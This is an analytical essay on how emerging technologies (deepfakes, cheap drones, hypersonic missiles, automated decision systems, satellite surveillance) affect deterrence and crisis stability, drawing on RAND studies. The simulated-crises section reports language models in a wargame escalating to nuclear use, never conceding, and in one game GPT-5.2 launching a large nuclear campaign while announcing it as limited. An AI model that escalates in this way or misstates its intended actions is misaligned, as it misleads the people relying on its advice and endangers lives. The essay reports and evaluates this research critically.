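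Forgeries have since improved. During the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, a deepfake showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. It received hundreds of thousands of views, and some Indian news outlets repeated the claim. There is no evidence that it affected either government's decisions. These cases give some support to RAND's concern about confusion and delay, but neither shows that deepfakes can make deterrence fail.

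### Have cheap drones changed the argument?

Drones are harder to reconcile with the claim that single technologies rarely matter much. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and attacked several air bases. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated that about 20 were hit and around 10 of those destroyed. Even by the US estimate, Russia suffered a large loss of expensive bombers to very cheap weapons.

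Perhaps the best counterexample is Azerbaijan, which attacked Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh on 27 September 2020, the month the RAND team finished its research. Azerbaijan's motive dated back to an unfavourable ceasefire in 1994, long before it acquired Turkish and Israeli drones. It used the drones to destroy much of the opposing armour and air defence, and won in 44 days. But Azerbaijan also had a much larger military budget and strong Turkish support, so it is difficult to tell whether the drones led it to attack or only made its victory quicker.

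The Council on Geostrategy is more cautious, arguing that drones changed tactics and perhaps the outcome of campaigns in Ukraine, Syria, Libya and the Caucasus, but did not undermine strategic deterrence. It notes that none of these wars was between nuclear powers.

The other reply is that drones succeeded as part of a larger system. According to Kott and colleagues, Starlink reportedly let Ukraine control aerial and naval drones in ways that Viasat might not have supported. Ukraine used naval drones together with aerial drones and missiles to drive Russia's fleet from the western Black Sea. Individual drones are also unreliable. Watling and Reynolds estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small explosive drones failed to reach their targets, so Ukraine had to launch 2.5 to 5 on average for each one that arrived. It could keep this up only with mass production, trained operators and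 constant changes to tactics and radio links.

This reply is convincing about how drones work, but it doesn't fully justify RAND's emphasis. Cheap drones, commercial satellite links and quickly trained operators are much easier to combine than the sophisticated packages in the study, so weaker states and defenders can use them too. Mazarr and colleagues partly recognised this opportunity, suggesting that networks of drones and precision weapons could increase the threat to advancing forces. An invasion fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait, about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, would be exposed to many of the weapons that Russia's ships faced in the Black Sea. If Chinese leaders recognise that risk, drones may already be strengthening deterrence by denial.

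### What the Air Force should do

Mazarr and colleagues advise the US Air Force to study how rivals think before it studies their technology. Their practical recommendations follow from the fear of paralysis. They call secure information networks a precondition for effective deterrence, because excellent aircraft and munitions are of limited use if an enemy can break the links between them. They propose starting with a demanding "network resilience audit" of the whole service. Ukraine's experience suggests the audit should measure both how well each base can keep intruders out and how quickly it can restore communications.

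They also recommend an audit of drones and counter-drone defences, because they feared the effort would be split among dozens of poorly coordinated programmes. The Pentagon has recently begun a much larger reorganisation to address that problem. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to unite the military's drone efforts. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each service will also create its own component command.

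The new command is still mostly a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a DefenseScoop article, describes a memo of 30 November that sets targets of 1 October 2027 for initial operations and 7 January for naming a nominee for commander. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to stop American drones than the drones cost.

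Hegseth compared cheap drones to the English longbow at Agincourt in 1415. Vincent points out that Hegseth did not mention that France eventually won the war. The comparison therefore fits RAND's argument that a new weapon can win a battle without deciding the larger conflict.

Mazarr and colleagues recommend developing sensors, drones and precision weapons jointly with allies, so that countries under attack can fight for longer without American help. Progress appears to have been slow. In *The Department of the Air Force and Integrated Deterrence*, Mazarr, Grill and Habib (2024) found that the department's practical ability to work with allies fell well short of its ambitions.

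"Disrupting Deterrence" gives highest priority to developing operating concepts, meaning agreed ways of using forces and technologies together, and training the force to apply them. Biddle's research provides the historical model. After 1918, some armies learned to survive modern firepower by spreading out, using cover and coordinating small units with supporting fire. Others had similar weapons but suffered far heavier losses because they did not adapt. The Air Force's main effort in 2020 was joint all-domain command and control, a plan to connect sensors and weapons across all the services. The RAND team considered this an important step but only a small part of what was needed. The team also found that nobody was clearly responsible for integrating the Air Force's technologies. A new command may solve that problem for drones, but they are only one part of the combinations that worried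 the team most.

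## When could technology push a crisis towards war?

A weapon that could give an aggressor a quick victory can also frighten a government into a war it does not want. Mazarr and colleagues think emerging technologies threaten the effectiveness of deterrence mainly around Taiwan and the South China Sea, but they consider the threat to its stability more general. They single out hypersonic weapons and systems that respond automatically to an attack as dangers to stability.

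### Six sources of instability

Mazarr and colleagues describe six ways in which technology could make a crisis more dangerous:

- New routes of attack, such as cyberattacks and drone swarms, make a government less sure that it could absorb a blow. It may then strike first, or launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack.
- A faster pace of conflict leaves leaders less time to check a warning.
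- Arms racing feeds mutual fear, because each side buys weapons to avoid falling behind the other.
- Ambiguity about how well a weapon works, or how a rival will use it, encourages both sides to plan for the worst.
- Gray-zone campaigns can escalate when the government running them is too confident that they will stay below the threshold of war.
- Proliferation gives non-state groups tools that could upset relations between states.

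In the earlier first-strike calculation, ambiguity would raise each side's estimate of the chance of being attacked, while a faster weapon would increase what each side could lose by waiting. A faster pace matters within minutes, whereas arms racing and proliferation work over years.

Mazarr and colleagues note that speed could also strengthen deterrence if both sides doubted they could react to each other in time. They suggest that the situation may matter more than the weapon, because governments worry most about a weapon when they expect its owner to use it.

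### Hypersonic weapons and shorter warning

Hypersonic weapons travel at more than five times the speed of sound. Long-range ballistic missiles have done so since the 1950s, but the newer weapons fly much lower and can manoeuvre on the way. A rocket carries a hypersonic glide vehicle into the upper atmosphere and releases it to glide at an altitude of roughly 40 to 100 kilometres. A hypersonic cruise missile flies at about 20 to 30 kilometres. It also starts on a rocket, but then switches to a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel with oxygen from the air rushing through it.

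A low-flying weapon gives ground radar less warning because the Earth's curve hides it for longer. By simple geometry, a radar could see a ballistic warhead 1,000 kilometres up from about 3,700 kilometres away, but a glide vehicle 40 kilometres up from only about 700 kilometres away. At 6 kilometres per second, the warhead would arrive about ten minutes after the radar could first see it. The glide vehicle would arrive after about four minutes, even at half that speed. Satellites can detect either launch, so the defender may know that something is coming, but it may not know where the glide vehicle is going because the vehicle can change course late in its flight.

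Mazarr and colleagues worry most about strikes on command centres, because a government that fears losing its leaders and communications in the first minutes of a war has a reason to act early. Hypersonic weapons might also tempt a government to try a small, precise strike during a crisis, which older long-range systems could have carried out only with nuclear weapons or a very large force. The target country could mistake even a limited strike for a nuclear attack, since these missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. In August 2020 Russia warned that it would treat any ballistic missile fired at its territory as a nuclear attack.

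Cost limits the danger from hypersonic weapons. Mazarr and colleagues doubted that any major power could afford enough of them to threaten strategic stability, although they had no precise prices. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2023 that hypersonic missiles would cost about a third more than comparable ballistic missiles with manoeuvrable warheads. A rich country could still buy a few dozen at that price to use against command centres. The United States missed its target of having a deployable system in 2022, while China had already paraded the DF-17, a missile with a glide vehicle, in October 2019.

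Combat has made hypersonic weapons look less formidable. Russia first fired its Kinzhal missile at Ukraine in March 2022, and a Patriot battery shot one down over Kyiv in May 2023. But the Kinzhal is a ballistic missile launched from an aircraft, so the interception is weak evidence about defence against glide vehicles. Ukrainian investigators also identified debris from a Zircon, a hypersonic cruise missile, after an attack on Kyiv in February 2024. Neither weapon has paralysed Ukraine's leadership. However, the war is a poor test of how much these weapons threaten stability, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to launch in a panic.

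### Why faster weapons encourage automation

Mazarr and colleagues divide decision support systems into three levels. The simplest systems use fixed rules to sort and display data for a human decision-maker. More advanced systems compare possible actions and recommend some. The most ambitious would replace human judgement in uncertain, strategic decisions. An automated response system connects such software to weapons, and might choose targets for missile defences or even respond to an enemy's moves with little human involvement.

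Faster weapons make this kind of automation attractive. Suppose that a missile arrives 12 minutes after detection. Officers need five minutes to confirm the warning and three to brief the president, which leaves four for the president to decide. If a new missile arrives in eight minutes, the president has no time to decide. Software that confirms the warning in one minute would restore those four minutes. Mazarr and colleagues also note that automation could offset some of the time pressure that hypersonic weapons create.

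But a rival cannot easily tell how a government will use the time it has saved. The rival sees an opponent that could now respond four minutes sooner, and it may automate its own forces to keep up. If both governments use their software to act sooner instead of thinking for longer, the crisis will move faster. Mazarr and colleagues fear that several automated systems reacting to one another could turn a local clash into a global war. They compare the risk to automated stock trading, which has run out of control several times.

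Speed is especially dangerous if the software is wrong. Machine learning depends on the quality of its data and copes badly with unfamiliar events, such as a nuclear attack. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He was right, as sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. An automated response would have needed a rule for that situation in advance.

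In 2020 the RAND team called the automation of strategic decisions a "distant possibility". That judgement still looks right for the decision to launch nuclear weapons, which no government has publicly handed to AI. Automation at the two lower levels has advanced quickly. In 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to combine intelligence and help identify targets, and the Pentagon awarded four leading AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each.

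Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, drew the same distinction in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He said that nobody was giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that AI was already advising human strategists. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise argues that AI will affect nuclear strategy mainly by changing how people think about escalation and risk. AI's advisory role is reassuring only if people have time to question the advice. A president who has four minutes to decide and only one recommendation may have little real choice, despite keeping formal control.

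### What happened in simulated crises

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which players fought a conventional conflict using autonomous systems and chose how much freedom to give them. The players used these settings to signal resolve, and the speed of the systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The paper concludes that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict.

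Giving up control can make a threat more credible, because the other side knows that the defender may be unable to back down. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggest that automation may make nuclear threats more credible for this reason. So giving up control could strengthen deterrence while also making an accidental war more likely.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced the human players with language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash acted as the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from a list of options that ranged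 from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the affected side knew.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with strategic nuclear threats or worse | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
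| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme move. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of games, but these included alerts and posturing as well as threats, so the figure is not the rate of nuclear use. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

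GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game it was restrained for 18 turns, then ordered a large nuclear campaign near the deadline while describing the move as limited. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack based on the earlier restraint. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so some of the difference may come from other features of those scenarios.

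These results are a good reason to test a language model before trusting its advice in a crisis, but they are much weaker evidence about what governments would do. The models had no population to protect and no allies or generals to persuade, and every game produced a winner, which may have encouraged them to treat the crisis as a contest. Real leaders have often accepted awkward compromises, as John F. Kennedy did in 1962 when he secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human behaviour.

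### Can nuclear forces still hide?

The danger of a crisis depends partly on whether each side's nuclear forces could survive a first strike. Mazarr and colleagues conclude that none of the technologies they examined appears able to disable the US nuclear deterrent. They treat information warfare and hypersonic weapons as partial exceptions, because either could contribute to an attempt to do so. An attacker would have to disable US silo-based missiles, bombers and submarines almost at once, and submarines at sea are the hardest to find.

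Better surveillance is the main challenge to this conclusion. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, argue that new technologies could together allow states to track submarines, bombers and mobile missile launchers persistently. Change is especially fast in space, where the number of satellites launched each year rose from an average of about 100 in 2000–2010 to more than 2,800 in 2023. The company Planet could photograph a given place about six times a day with its 21 SkySat satellites, and planned to raise this to as many as 30 times a day.

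More frequent photographs would make it easier to find a launcher that relies on moving to survive. With six evenly spaced photographs a day, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could move up to 160 kilometres in the four hours between them, leaving the attacker about 80,000 square kilometres to search. With 30 photographs a day, the interval would fall to 48 minutes and the search area to about 3,200 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would narrow the search further, while clouds, tunnels and decoys would make it harder. Even after finding the launcher, the attacker would need to keep track of it while the attacking missile was in flight.

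Destroying most of a force may also not be enough. Suppose an attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher. It would have about a 60 percent chance of destroying all of them if there were ten, but only about a 0.6 percent chance if there were 100, and on average five of the 100 would survive. The claim about the US deterrent is therefore fairly convincing, but it would not automatically apply to a small arsenal such as North Korea's. The calculation also assumes that surviving launchers could still receive orders, and an attack on communications could disable many of them at once.

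New technology can also help the side that is hiding. Fetter and Sankaran expect it to offer more robust communications and better ways to deceive an attacker. Large groups of small satellites could replace the few early-warning and communications satellites that nuclear forces now depend on, so an enemy would have to destroy many more satellites.

China's nuclear forces are more exposed than America's, but probably still secure. RAND's four-volume series *Denial Without Disaster* treats China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack as settled. Some Chinese military researchers are less confident. One volume, *Keeping a U.S.-China Conflict over Taiwan Under the Nuclear Threshold* (Geist, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, 2024), quotes articles warning that AI-aided surveillance could help the United States find and destroy China's mobile missiles. The articles are not official policy.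 But a 2013 Chinese military text discusses launching missiles on warning of a nuclear attack, before the enemy's warheads land, and China's missile force practised this in 2017. Such a policy protects the missiles but makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

Russia has a much larger arsenal than China, spread across silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers. Ukraine's drone attack of June 2025 destroyed some of the bombers but left the rest of the arsenal intact. A Ukrainian attack in May 2024 was arguably more worrying for stability because it damaged a radar at Armavir that is part of Russia's nuclear early-warning system. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which suggests that such an attack need not cause immediate escalation. But in a direct war with the United States, Russian leaders might have interpreted the same attack as preparation for a first strike.

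### How a conventional war could turn nuclear

*Denial Without Disaster* examines this kind of misunderstanding in a war over Taiwan around 2030. Geist and colleagues describe 17 ways such a war could lead China to use nuclear weapons first, despite its promise not to. In the "use it or lose it" pathway, the United States may not be trying to destroy China's nuclear weapons, but its conventional strikes sink Chinese missile submarines and damage the bases that support mobile missiles. Chinese officers tell their leaders that they can no longer guarantee the nuclear force will survive, and the leaders decide to use it while they can.

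China could also misread American aims. If the United States bombed railway junctions to stop troops reaching the coast, Chinese leaders might conclude that it wanted to cut off their cities and wreck the economy. Decoy drones protecting a few bombers could look like a much larger raid. Geist and colleagues think the choice of targets is probably the most important influence on escalation that the United States controls.

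The rate of attack could also affect how China's leaders interpret it. The United States carried out about 1,200 strikes in the first 24 hours of the 1991 Gulf War. A similar opening against China might look like an attempt to overthrow its government. Slower strikes would give Chinese leaders more time to understand what was happening, but they might also prolong the war, increase casualties and even lead to defeat. This trade-off is a problem for an air force that hopes to deter China by promising a rapid, overwhelming response.

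Buying more anti-ship weapons would ease the dilemma. In another volume of the series, Cochran, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied how current and former US officials played wargames about Taiwan. Most players first tried to stop the invasion fleet, then turned to targets on the Chinese mainland when the war went badly. A shortage of suitable anti-ship munitions added to the pressure to strike the mainland. The recommendation to buy more of these weapons seems sound even if many of the 17 pathways are far-fetched, because sinking the fleet is also the most direct way to defend Taiwan.

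### Limits and crisis communication

Mazarr and colleagues recommend international limits on the number of hypersonic weapons and on the deployment of fully autonomous weapons, and agreed norms for automated decisions. They also want better crisis communication links and closer personal ties between American air force leaders and their Russian and Chinese counterparts. They argue that a cap on hypersonic weapons would suit the United States, which is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage from them and has other uses for the money.

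Missiles are easier to limit than software because inspectors can count launchers and other countries can observe flight tests. A drone may look the same whether a person or a program chooses its targets, and a government could change the program after an inspection. Limits on missiles still need political support. New START, the last treaty restricting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, covered Russia's Avangard glide vehicle but expired in February 2026.

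Governments have made more progress on principles. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They included no way to verify this and did not specify how far AI could shape the warnings and advice that leaders would rely on to decide.

Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. That would be a much broader commitment than the one on nuclear weapons, but neither government put it in writing. The channel for AI incidents that Washington had announced after a summit in September may prove more useful in a crisis, provided that both governments answer each other's calls. It is close to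 what the RAND team recommended.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft them. The governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. Russia has resisted binding rules, and the United States had proposed a slower path to a non-binding agreement. Rules for weapons that choose their own targets also might not cover software used to warn a president that an attack is under way.
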